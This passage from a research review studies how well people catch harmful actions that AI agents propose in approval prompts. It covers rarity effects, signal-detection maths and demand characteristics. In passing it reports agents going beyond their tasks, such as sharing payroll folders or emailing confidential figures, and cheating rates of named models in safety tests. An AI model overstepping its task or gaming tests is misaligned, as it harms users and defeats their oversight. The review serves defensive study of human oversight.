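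Preferences were misleading too. Among the people making their own judgments, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, although the photographs had helped them more when the AI was wrong. In the prediction experiment, 62% preferred the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

This does not rule out prediction tasks for approval prompts. Predicting the AI's answer took a different skill from judging the food, especially as participants already knew the true fat content. But predicting that a link will expose the payroll is a large part of deciding whether to allow it, so measures of prediction and decision should agree more closely for approval prompts.

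The mismatch probably arose because participants had to study the explanations to predict the AI's answers, but could largely ignore them when making their own judgments. The same reasoning applies to approval prompts, where prediction questions can also make people read more carefully.

Asking people to think aloud may cause the same problem. Eleven people described their reasoning while making the food judgments, and eight of them preferred the photographs. Their preferences were closer to those in the prediction experiment than to those of people who made the same judgments silently. The group is too small to be conclusive, but having to talk about the explanations may have made people examine them more closely.

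### Approving something nobody asked for

Even a perfect measure of comprehension would not always match people's decisions, because people can understand an action and want it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* gives the clearest example. Its 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day. The 34 who decided on every action allowed the seven actions that went beyond the task 40.3% of the time on average. Of those seven, they allowed the call to the airport 88.2% of the time and the public post about travelling only 20.6% of the time.

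Failure to read the prompts is unlikely to explain the 88.2%. Someone who approves every prompt without reading it would also approve the public post, so the share of such people can't be much higher than the 20.6% who allowed the post. That figure represents only seven of 34 people, but even allowing for chance, the share could be only as high as about 37%, far below 88.2%. Participants also spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision, long enough to read a short sentence.

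Misunderstanding is also an unlikely explanation, because the prompt clearly described the action as a call to the airport to confirm the user's flight. Some participants may have thought the call was part of the task, but many probably just considered it helpful. The instructions gave them no reason to think approving it was a mistake. They were asked to decide as if they were supervising a new assistant, and a screen before the task said there were no right or wrong answers.

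The reasons for the other approvals are less clear. About 35% of participants let the agent read their bank transactions. Some may have wanted help with their budget, while others may not have considered what else the transactions would reveal. Researchers can't tell these two groups apart from clicks alone.

The study treats authorisation and preference as separate standards. A task could require an action that the participant would rather the agent asked about first, or the agent could go beyond the task in a way the participant welcomed. Before the simulated day, participants said whether an assistant should take certain kinds of action automatically, only after asking, or never.

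Those earlier answers did not reliably predict later decisions. In the group that set its own rules, 56 prompts were about actions beyond the task that the participant had said an assistant should never take. Participants approved 24 of them, or 43%. The study cannot show whether they misread the prompt, changed their minds, or found a specific $12 insurance policy more acceptable than the "optional add-on or pass" in the earlier question.

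Preferences can also change the standard by which people judge an agent's work. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six, and decided that five was probably good enough. A researcher who compared the result with the request would record an error, but the participant had neither overlooked nor misunderstood anything.

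### Three questions about one action

Researchers can distinguish these cases by asking three separate questions about a proposed action: what would it do, did the user ask for it, and do you want it to happen? Researchers can work out the correct answers to the first two beforehand, but the third has no correct answer if participants are deciding for themselves rather than following an assigned user's wishes.

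For people who approved the folder link, the answers might look like this:

| What would it do? | Did the user ask for it? | Do you want it? | Likely reason for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My colleague could open the budget" | Yes | Yes | Didn't read or didn't understand |
| "Anyone with the link could open the payroll" | Yes | Yes | Misremembered or misread the request |
| "Anyone with the link could open the payroll" | No | Yes | Doesn't mind |
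| "Anyone with the link could open the payroll" | No | No | Clicked out of habit or haste |

The first row still has two possible explanations. To separate them, the researcher can show the prompt again and repeat the first question. Someone who now answers correctly probably hadn't read the prompt properly, while someone who still thinks after rereading it that only the colleague will get access has misunderstood the setting. Before showing the prompt again, the researcher can also ask whether it mentioned a file or a folder. Someone who remembers "folder" and "anyone with the link" but gets the effect wrong has read at least part of the prompt.

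Like the surprise question, these questions should be put to each person only once, without warning and before they see any result. Asking immediately after the click gives people less time to forget the prompt. Because each person can be questioned only once, the method needs many participants. If 300 people see the folder link and 40% approve it, the study has only 120 approvals to explain. If 30% of those 120 people don't mind the link, the margin of error on that 30% is about eight percentage points.

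People who refuse should answer the same questions, since someone who never shares folders may refuse the link without understanding it.

The third question is the least reliable because people who have just approved an action may not want to admit that they didn't want it. To avoid relying on their answers, researchers can add a third randomly assigned group to the earlier comparison between people who only decide and people who predict the outcome first. This group gets a plain explanation of the action's effects, takes a short quiz to confirm they understand it, and then decides.

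In the invented figures for that comparison, 60% of people approved the folder link with the ordinary prompt and 35% after making a prediction. Suppose 20% still approve it after an explanation of exactly what it does. That 20% is an estimate of how many people don't mind what the link does. The 15-point difference between the prediction and explanation groups is an estimate of how many would approve because they don't understand the prompt even after reading it. The remaining 25 points are approvals that closer reading would have prevented. For the call to the airport, close to 88% of each group might approve, which would suggest that neither reading nor understanding was the problem.

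These estimates assume that reading and explanation affect approval only by improving people's knowledge. But an explanation that mentions strangers and salaries may also sound like a warning, and participants may refuse because they think the researcher wants them to. Researchers should therefore explain the harmless twin, the link to the press releases, in the same neutral detail. If people also start to refuse that link, some of the apparent gain in understanding is extra caution.

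A user may click "Allow" because they didn't read the prompt, misunderstood it or don't mind the result. The three-group comparison shows how common each reason is, and the questions after the click help identify a particular person's reason. None of the studies discussed here combined the two methods. Confidence ratings can't replace either one, because a user can feel certain that they were right to click "Allow" in all three cases.

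## How does the rarity of harmful actions change the results?

Most experiments described so far made harmful actions common. Hossain and colleagues made half of the proposed actions harmful, and about a third of the commands in the browser game were threats. In ordinary use, a person may see hundreds of harmless actions for every harmful one. This matters because people tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

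### Evidence from X-rays, blood cells and email

*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) is the best-known demonstration that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, got similar results from ten people who looked for a tool among 3 to 18 photographs of everyday objects. A message told them in advance whether tools would be common or rare. The paper doesn't report d′ or c, but both can be calculated from its average error rates. A false alarm here means reporting a tool that isn't there, which is similar to refusing a harmless action.

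| Images with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 |

Misses tripled while sensitivity (d′) stayed the same. The three d′ values match so closely partly by luck, since each row contains only about four to seven false alarms, but the rise in the criterion is large.

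Experts also miss more when targets are rare. Wolfe's later review, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes a study in which radiologists read 100 breast scans, half of them showing cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers also mixed the same 100 cases into the hospital's normal workload over many months. Screening typically finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, and spreading out the added cases kept the rate close to that. The radiologists missed about 30% of the added cancers during normal work, more than double their miss rate in the test session. A test session differs from a working day in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

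The rarity of each kind of target also seems to matter. In a phone game about airport security, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, if this holds for agents, a user who often sees misaddressed emails could still often miss a rarer problem, such as a public folder link.

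Checking email is more like reviewing approval prompts than reading X-rays is, and the evidence from email is mixed. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), people handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. But at the 1% rate, each person saw only three attacks. *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023) tried to replicate the result with real emails and a larger set of messages, at rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. It found no significant differences in misses, criterion or sensitivity. That doesn't rule out an effect, but it is a good reason not to assume that the numbers from image searches apply to text.

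*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on a platform that pays people to label medical images. The 290 participants competed for prizes of up to $30 by judging whether white blood cells were blasts, which the instructions in the researchers' earlier studies described as cancerous. Two-thirds of the images needed labels, and 20% of these were blasts. The other third came with feedback, and the researchers set the share of blasts among them to either 20% or 50%. Blasts therefore made up 20% or 30% of all the images people saw.

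When 20% of the feedback images showed blast cells, people missed about 35–40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. When 50% did, they missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, even though the images they had to label were the same. The feedback had changed how common they expected blasts to be, or how ready they were to report one.

### When approving almost everything is the best strategy

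It can be sensible to refuse less readily when harmful actions are rare. Let x be how suspicious an action seems, measured from the point halfway between the average impressions of harmful and harmless actions. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a harmful action is e^(d′x) times as likely as a harmless one to give an impression of x. If p is the proportion of actions that are harmful, the odds that this action is harmful are e^(d′x) × p/(1 − p).

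If a miss and a false refusal are equally costly, the user should refuse whenever those odds are better than even. The best criterion is the value of x at which they are exactly even:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′

If a miss costs k times as much as a false refusal, the best criterion is lower:

c = ln[(1 − p)/(kp)]/d′

People who used the consequence display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment had a d′ of 1.77. If half of all actions are harmful and the costs are equal, the best criterion for them is 0, which gives a catch rate of about 81%. If 1% are harmful, it is ln(99)/1.77, or 2.60, and the catch rate drops to about 4%. The table shows what the best criterion would produce at other base rates, always with the same ability to recognise harm:

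| Base rate | Catch rate, equal costs | False refusals, equal costs | Catch rate, a miss costs 50 times as much | False refusals, a miss costs 50 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 19% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 10% | 36% | 2% | 97% | 53% |
| 1% | 4% | under 0.1% | 69% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 21% | 0.5% |

If 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, someone who kept the criterion at 0 would miss about two of them and wrongly refuse about 186 harmless ones. Someone who used the criterion of 2.60 would catch only 4% of the harmful actions but would make about ten mistakes in total, nearly all of them misses.

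Treating a leaked payroll and a needless refusal as equally bad is unrealistic. If a leak is 50 times as bad, the best catch rate when 1% of actions are harmful is about 69%. People seem to respond to the stakes, though perhaps not enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately, but that rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

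The formula also predicts that rarity matters less when harmful actions are easy to recognise. With a d′ of 5 and equal costs, the catch rate falls only from 99% when half of actions are harmful to 94% when 1% are. This may be why *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, in a task the paper describes as relatively easy. Rarity should likewise have less effect on the catch rate for an agent's plainly destructive commands than for its subtle ones.

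People adjust to rarity, but often by less than they should according to the formula. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the criterion rose by 0.78 when the share of images with tools fell from 50% to 2%. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best adjustment would have been a rise of 1.04.

Epping and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Some of their participants gave a probability that each cell was a blast, and the researchers recalibrated each person's answers to match how often that person's feedback images were blasts. With blasts at 20% throughout, this correction raised the miss rate to 58% and lowered false alarms to around 3%. The error rates before the correction imply a d′ of roughly 1.5, for which the formula predicts 58% misses and 5% false alarms at a 20% base rate. More accurate probabilities led to more missed blasts because a cell had to look very suspicious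 before "blast" became the more likely answer.

A low catch rate therefore doesn't necessarily show poor comprehension. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the planted commands. People with a d′ of 1.77 who weighed both errors equally would refuse the same share if they believed that about 3% of commands were dangerous. But 1.77 is probably too low for commands that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous. With a d′ of 3, testers would refuse that share only if they believed that about one command in 2,400 was dangerous. After dozens of harmless prompts, some may have believed that, but others may not have read the command at all.

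A study can test whether people can tell harmful actions from harmless ones by showing them a harmful action beside a closely matched harmless one and asking which is harmful. The base rate doesn't affect the result, because exactly one action in each pair is harmful. People with a d′ of 1.77 should choose correctly about 90% of the time, even if they would refuse only 4% of harmful actions at work, where such actions are rare.

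### Habit and fading attention

People may also miss rare targets because they answer out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff gave another ten people the same task, but added a key that reversed their previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools as tools became rarer. After corrections, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. Participants had noticed many of the tools they first missed a moment after pressing "absent".

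Calculating d′ and c would not distinguish a habit of pressing "absent" from a deliberately higher criterion, because both produce more misses and fewer false alarms. For approval prompts, a researcher could delay each approved action for five seconds and show an "Undo" button. If people often undo their approvals of harmful actions, they understood the prompt but clicked too soon.

Habit probably matters most when people answer quickly. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per image on average, while the median decision with Hossain and colleagues' plain prompt took 16.3 seconds. Radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and Fleck and Mitroff expected hasty responses to matter little for them. But the later hospital study found that radiologists missed more than twice as many cancers when cancer was rare, so hasty responses can't fully explain why people miss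 rare targets.

Another possibility is that people stop looking carefully. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students who searched for a T or an O among 24 similar letters. In the ordinary version of the task, the students missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at the target in 17.8% of the images that had one, which accounts for more than half of the misses. In the other misses, they looked straight at the target but didn't recognise it. An eye tracker could similarly distinguish users who never looked at "anyone with the link" from those who looked but saw nothing wrong with it.

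Sawyer reports in *Cyber Vigilance* that people who monitored a simulated computer network did worse when threats were rarer and when events came faster. The participants also reported a high mental workload, which suggests that watching for rare threats is tiring as well as dull.

If attention fades, people take in less evidence and their sensitivity should fall. If only their criterion for refusing rises, they should catch fewer harmful actions and also refuse fewer safe ones, while their sensitivity stays the same. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes the second pattern as typical of searches for rare targets. Wolfe's review also treats the criterion as an important part of the explanation, but not all of it. Cox contrasts this rise in the criterion with prevalence-induced concept change, in which people expand a category to include borderline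 cases as clear examples become rare. A user who rarely sees a serious threat might therefore start refusing mildly unusual actions, which would raise the false refusal rate.

These explanations suggest different remedies. An "Undo" button should help if the cause is habit, and shorter sessions should help if it is fading attention. If the criterion is the problem, telling users how much harm a leak would do might help more. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people wait before they could respond did not eliminate the effect, so disabling the "Allow" button for a few seconds might achieve little.

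### What a refusal is worth

Rarity also makes a refusal weaker evidence that an action is harmful. Suppose an agent shows 10,000 approval prompts, of which 10 are for harmful actions. A very good reviewer refuses 90% of the harmful actions and 3% of the harmless ones. The reviewer then makes 9 correct refusals and about 300 wrong ones, so only about 3% of refusals are correct.

This share is the predictive value of a refusal. With catch rate H, false refusal rate F and base rate p, it is:

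pH/[pH + (1 − p)F]

If half of the actions were harmful, 97% of the same reviewer's refusals would be correct. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, 84% of refusals with the consequence display were correct. With those same catch and false refusal rates, only about one refusal in 190 would be correct if 0.1% of actions were harmful.

A user who refuses that often will repeatedly stop an agent from doing useful work and rarely learn of any danger avoided, so they have good reason to refuse less. For half of the refusals in the first example to be correct, the reviewer could wrongly refuse only 0.09% of harmless actions while still catching 90% of harmful ones. A laboratory study would need thousands of harmless prompts to measure a false refusal rate that low.

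Adding reviewers helps only if their decisions are combined in the right way. In one of Epping and colleagues' earlier studies, students missed 51.1% of blasts when 10% of cells were blasts. A majority vote of seven students did even worse, because the typical student misjudged blasts more often than not. If three independent reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, a majority vote would catch about 5%. Blocking a command when any of the three refused it would catch about 35%, but would also raise a false refusal rate of 3% to almost 9%. Real reviewers tend to miss the same things, so catches would probably increase by less than this.

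### How many people a study needs

Planting one harmful action per person gives each participant a realistic experience, but each person then contributes only one decision that counts towards the catch rate. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new prompt raises the catch rate from 14% to 24%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual two-sided 5% test, the approximate number of people in each group is:

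n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.14 and p₂ is 0.24, which gives about 240 people per group, or 480 in total. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 14% to 19%, would take about 860 per group.

The harmless prompts take up most of the time. At eight seconds per decision, a session with one harmful action in 100 takes about 13 minutes. With one in 1,000, it takes more than two hours, and 480 such sessions would take over 1,000 hours.

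Researchers can recruit fewer people by planting several harmful actions in each session, but they then need more planted actions in total, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. With m planted actions per person and a correlation of ρ between one person's decisions, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For five planted actions per person and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 2.2, so the study needs about 106 people per group instead of 240. To keep the base rate at 1%, however, each person must judge 500 prompts, which raises the total number of decisions per group from 24,000 to about 53,000. The first planted action may also put people on guard for the rest.

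A shorter session can still imitate a very low base rate. Users' expectations depend partly on what they have seen, and the chance that someone has seen no harmful actions in 50 prompts is about 61% at a base rate of 1% and 95% at 0.1%. A session with one harmful action planted after 50 harmless prompts therefore resembles a common situation in ordinary use, provided that the instructions don't make people expect an attack.

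### Comparing base rates directly

Planting one harmful action per person measures how often people catch harmful actions when they are rare, but it can't show how much the rarity affects the catch rate. To measure that effect, researchers need to randomly assign people to different base rates of harmful actions, as Wei did, and use the same harmful actions in each group. The group with the lowest base rate should be the largest. In a session of 300 prompts, it takes 80 people to produce 240 decisions about harmful actions at a base rate of 1%, but only four people at 20%. The second group still needs more than four people, because four are too few to represent anyone else.

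When harmful actions are rare, a longer session shows each person more of them but also causes fatigue. If the low-rate group works for two hours and the high-rate group for ten minutes, the comparison mixes the effect of rarity with the effect of fatigue. Every group should work for the same length of time, with harmful actions at random positions. Fleck and Mitroff gave each participant all three base rates, with half of them starting at the highest and half at the lowest. This keeps differences between people from affecting the comparison, although expectations from one part can carry over into the next.

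### Fake threats in real luggage

Airports can test security screeners during their ordinary work. Becker and colleagues describe threat image projection, a system that inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray of a traveller's bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately shows that it was a test. Many countries require the system, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take remedial training.

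An agent could test its user in a similar way by occasionally showing a fake request to share the Finance folder. The software would record the answer, do nothing to the folder and then explain the test. Over several months, this could measure how often people catch harmful requests in their own work, without filling a laboratory session with harmless prompts.

Fake threats also change the behaviour they are used to measure. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students searched 250 images for a T among Ls, and 10% of the images contained a T. Some students also got 50 test images that always contained a T and came with feedback, which raised the overall share of images with a T to 25%. These students found more of the real targets. In the eye-tracking experiment, the test images raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%. A further experiment suggested that the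 benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone.

An organisation that wants its employees to catch more harmful actions may welcome this, but a researcher who wants to know how people behave without fake threats should use very few of them. The hospital study kept them rare by spreading its 100 cases over many months.

The benefit may also be limited to the kind of target used in the tests. When all the test images contained one target letter, students got no better at finding the other. Fake folder links might train users to notice folder links while leaving them just as likely to approve a harmful script. False alarms can also increase. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven remedies in an earlier set of experiments improved the detection of rare targets. That remedy, a burst of common targets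 with feedback, also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases was no better for finding cancers than having two people read each scan.

### Choosing a realistic base rate

No single base rate is realistic for all agents. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on tasks least, in 0.8% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios are not a sample of ordinary use, and cheating is only one kind of harmful behaviour, so the figures are more useful for comparing agents than for setting a base rate.

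These rates are also per run, not per action. If each run contained 50 proposed actions and each cheating run contained one bad action, the rates would be about 0.02%, 0.08% and 1.3% of actions. If users learn from experience how often each agent misbehaves, the same user with the same skill should then behave quite differently with different agents.

Harmful actions can also be much more or less common among prompts than among all of an agent's actions, because many agents ask about only some of what they do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 39% of the agent's actions went beyond the task, but after an automated reviewer filtered them, such actions made up 70% of the prompts people saw. A filter that blocks obvious attacks before anyone sees them instead makes attacks rarer among the prompts. As automation removes more attacks, people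 become more likely to miss those that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox".

Researchers should measure how often the prompts that users of a particular agent would see, after any automatic filtering, propose harmful actions. If that rate is unknown, they could use the same set of prompts to test one group with 10% harmful actions, a second with 1%, and a third with a single harmful action after 100 harmless ones. If users catch a similar share of the harmful actions in all three groups, the base rate matters little for that kind of action. If the share falls steeply as harmful actions become rarer, a study with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions will greatly overstate how well users stop harm at work.

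## What changes when participants know they are being tested?

Study participants often have more reason than ordinary users to expect harmful actions. They nearly always know they are in a study, and they may also know that it concerns safety, or even that the researchers have planted harmful actions. Players of the browser game knew they were looking for threats, whereas Anthropic's testers knew only that someone was evaluating them. Blinding means keeping participants unaware of which behaviour the researchers are measuring.

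### Why this knowledge can raise or lower the catch rate

Demand characteristics are cues that show participants what a researcher expects and so change their behaviour. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) counted among these cues rumours about the study, the way researchers recruit people, and the procedure itself. Orne argued that most participants want to be a "good subject" who helps the study succeed, and that they mostly respond to the cues without realising it.

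Being in a study makes people willing to do odd things. When Orne's team asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they typically asked "Why?", while others who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked "Where?" These informal trials had three or four people per group, but they suggest one way a study could lower the catch rate. A participant may allow the link to the Finance folder because the researchers supplied the agent and presumably want the task finished. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password), notes that being in a study may instead make people more cautious.

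Someone who knows that the study concerns safety has a reason to check what is in the folder. But they may also guess that the researchers expect them to refuse, and try to act as they would at work. Orne suspected that cues influence people most when they convey a study's purpose without being obvious, and that people who become fully aware of the purpose may overcorrect in an effort to be honest.

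Knowing that some actions are planted makes harmful actions seem more common, which should make participants more likely to refuse. The same knowledge could also lower the catch rate if participants find one planted action, assume it is the only one, and stop looking.

Orne's team showed that the setting alone can affect how participants respond. Participants spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, water and a sandwich. One group had a red "panic button" and believed they were in an experiment on sensory deprivation. A control group of ten had no button and knew they were controls. Although nobody had deprived them of anything, the group with the button showed more of the effects that researchers usually attribute to sensory deprivation on 13 of 14 measures. In a study of agents, a long consent form about data leaks could influence participants in a similar way.

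### Telling people that a study is about phishing

The most relevant experiment comes from research on email. Parsons and colleagues (2013), in *Phishing for the Truth*, asked 117 people to play a role and manage 50 emails, some of them phishing attempts. They told only half the participants that the study was testing whether people could identify phishing. The informed group handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide.

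According to Parsons and colleagues, the informed participants became better at telling phishing emails from real ones (their sensitivity improved), not just more suspicious of every email.

If participants in a study of approval prompts know its topic, they may read more carefully and catch more harmful actions without refusing any more harmless ones. The results would then look like good comprehension but overstate what the same people notice in everyday use. Researchers can't detect this problem by counting false refusals.

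Two other papers report this effect, but all three probably describe one experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent replications. *The design of phishing studies* reports that informed participants were better at telling the emails apart, and it describes the same kind of role-play with 117 people, half of them informed. *Why do some people manage phishing e‐mails better than others?* reports a similar advantage in a role-play session in a computer laboratory.

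Newer work suggests that people who are told the topic of a study don't always keep it in mind. Binghamton University reports experiments in which 977 people memorised numbers or details about work while looking for phishing messages. They detected far fewer when the memory task was demanding, even though they knew that phishing messages might appear. The DeGroote School of Business reports that well-timed reminders greatly improved detection. A participant who reads about safety in a consent form may therefore have forgotten it by the fortieth approval prompt, while a warning beside every prompt would keep reminding them.

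### Telling people what the researchers expect

Other experiments have found that people often don't change their behaviour when they learn a study's hypothesis. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,252 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. In one experiment, people divided a real dollar between themselves and a stranger. The researchers told one group that they expected the instructions to make people give more than usual, told another that they expected people to give less, and told a third nothing about what they expected.

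In the group that heard "more", 57% believed the hypothesis was about giving a large share, compared with 14% of those told nothing and 7% of those who heard "less". But the three groups gave almost the same amounts: 35, 32 and 31 cents respectively. Experiments on a moral dilemma and on political attitudes also found no significant effect. Pooling all three experiments, Woodley and colleagues could rule out average effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

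In five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents, Mummolo and Peterson likewise found no evidence that people changed their answers to suit the researchers. Stronger pressure can still change behaviour. Woodley and colleagues cite an earlier set of experiments in which telling people they would be doing the researchers a favour shifted behaviour by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations.

Results across the wider literature vary a lot. Coles and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, combined 252 results from 52 studies. On average, people's responses moved 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis, but a new result would probably fall between 0.46 standard deviations away from the hypothesis and 0.89 towards it.

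As a rough calculation, suppose participants would normally catch 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, but they think the researchers expect them to refuse. If that belief made a dangerous command seem 0.21 standard deviations more suspicious, they would catch about 19%. The two ends of the range would give catch rates of about 6% and 42%. These numbers are not forecasts, because the 52 studies were not about approving an agent's actions.

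These findings are consistent with the phishing experiment, because learning that a study is about phishing tells participants what to look for, while learning that researchers expect generosity tells them nothing new about how much money they want to keep. Woodley and colleagues also say that their results may not extend to perceptual or ambiguous tasks, or to less experienced participants. *Addressing Demand Artifacts in Psychological Research (and Beyond)* argues that the cues that matter are usually subtle ones that researchers haven't noticed, which experiments with openly stated hypotheses may miss.

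For approval prompts, the main risk is therefore probably that participants learn where to direct their attention, not that they want to please the researcher. A direct test would randomly assign people to hear only about their task, that the study concerns safety, or that some actions are planted, and then show every group the same prompts. None of the agent studies discussed here did this, but HAT-Lab came closest by varying how prominently it warned people about the agent's output.

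### Agent studies that give the topic away

Wu, Yang and colleagues deliberately drew attention to privacy in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants first answered questions about how important privacy was to them and what worried them most. They then made 20 sets of decisions about sharing data, five of which included data that the task didn't need. All 20 sets came with a warning that the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data.

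Wu and colleagues did this because they wanted to learn people's preferences so that a program could predict them, and they thought that people training a real assistant would have privacy in mind. This choice is defensible for a study of preferences, but it makes the results a poor estimate of how often people spot unnecessary requests without help.

Even so, participants shared a lot of data that the task didn't need. They had also chosen which data they thought the agent would need, so the researchers could compare their beliefs with their decisions. Participants agreed to share unnecessary data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. If the privacy questions and warnings made people more careful, ordinary users would share even more. The same cues could also have made people too reluctant to share data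 that a task did need. For example, participants withheld passport information 54% of the time, but the study had no group that skipped the privacy questions, so nobody can tell how much of that reluctance the questions caused.

The screening questions in *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) revealed the study's topic to participants. The study tested ConLeash, a program that lets users limit a permission, such as to one folder or one group of recipients. Before the session, the researchers asked the 16 participants how they usually handle permission prompts, how often they read the details, and how often they choose "Always Allow" just to make prompts stop. Thirteen admitted to choosing "Always Allow" for this reason. A person who has just admitted this may read more carefully than usual, or may click "Always Allow" to be consistent with their answer.

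The tasks also gave participants clues that they were being tested. In four of the six tasks that compared ConLeash with an ordinary prompt, the agent went beyond the request, such as by emailing confidential revenue figures to outside contractors. Because only two tasks were harmless, every participant had met at least one such problem by the end of the third task. One of the researchers also moderated each session by video call.

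These cues applied to both interfaces, so they can't easily explain why participants chose "Always Allow" more often with ConLeash (46.3% of decisions) than with the ordinary prompt (13.3%). They are a bigger problem for the participants' opinions, because three extra tasks used only ConLeash, which made it fairly obvious which interface the researchers had built. Fifteen of the 16 participants then said they preferred ConLeash, and all 16 said they would trust it over an automated check that disagreed with it, though some of this enthusiasm may have been politeness.

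Testing software on a computer doesn't remove the problem. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) reports that researchers often leave these cues uncontrolled because they assume computerised procedures are not affected by them. In one of its experiments, people who believed they were testing a research-based keyboard performed better and rated it more highly.

A new interface can also reveal the study's topic only to the group that uses it. In *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), participants learned the full aim only at the end, but those who tested protective measures saw them whenever they clicked on a link. The researchers suspected that these people had realised the study was about phishing, which could have made them more suspicious of genuine links. The consequence display that Hossain and colleagues tested could have had a similar effect, because a sentence about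 what an action will do is a hint that the action may be harmful. The display would give users the same hint at work, so part of this effect is a real benefit. Unlike users at work, though, participants could also infer that a researcher is probably testing whether they refuse. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by telling both groups the same amount about the topic.

### Naming only the task

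The simplest cover story is a true description of the participant's task. *Revealing the Hidden Effects of Phishing Emails* (2023) had participants play a personal assistant who sorted a boss's emails into folders. The researchers did not mention phishing until the sorting was done, when they asked participants to go through the emails again and label each one "phishing" or "non-phishing". HAT-Lab and Anthropic's experiment also gave people ordinary work to do.

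Asking about phishing at the end of a study is useful, and researchers could adapt the method for agents. Participants would first approve or refuse actions while preparing a budget report, then see the same prompts again and say which ones went beyond the request. If 15% refused the folder link while working but 70% picked it out afterwards, most people could recognise the problem but didn't do so until asked. Some of the gap would come from seeing the prompt twice. A separate group that only labels the prompts could help measure this effect.

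Participants still need to give consent. Researchers can ask them to agree to incomplete disclosure, with a statement such as "We are studying how people work with an AI agent, and we will explain some parts of the study only at the end." This statement is honest, but it may make participants wonder what the researchers are hiding. Using the same wording for every group at least keeps it from affecting one group more than another.

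Filler tasks and questions make a study's real purpose harder to guess. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) presented its study as unrelated to security. The researchers sent participants an email, then asked about its contents and about unrelated matters such as their email habits. Ten days later, when participants had no reason to expect anything more, the researchers sent them a phishing email. Questions that test whether participants are paying attention might make them more attentive than usual, which is partly why *URL Inspection Tasks* left such questions out.

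Within a single session, researchers can place the first planted action late. After 50 harmless prompts, participants have probably settled into a routine, and any suspicion that the consent form aroused may have faded. But fatigue could also lower the catch rate by then.

Some researchers don't tell people that they are in a study. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) sent a company's employees three simulated phishing emails between August and October 2021, at least two weeks apart. The researchers did not record what anyone typed into the fake login pages. The company's security staff explained the study by email afterwards and let people opt out, and 14 did. Keeping the study secret removes nearly every cue that people are being tested, but it replaces consent with a chance to object later, which employees miss if they never open the email.

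### After someone notices a planted action

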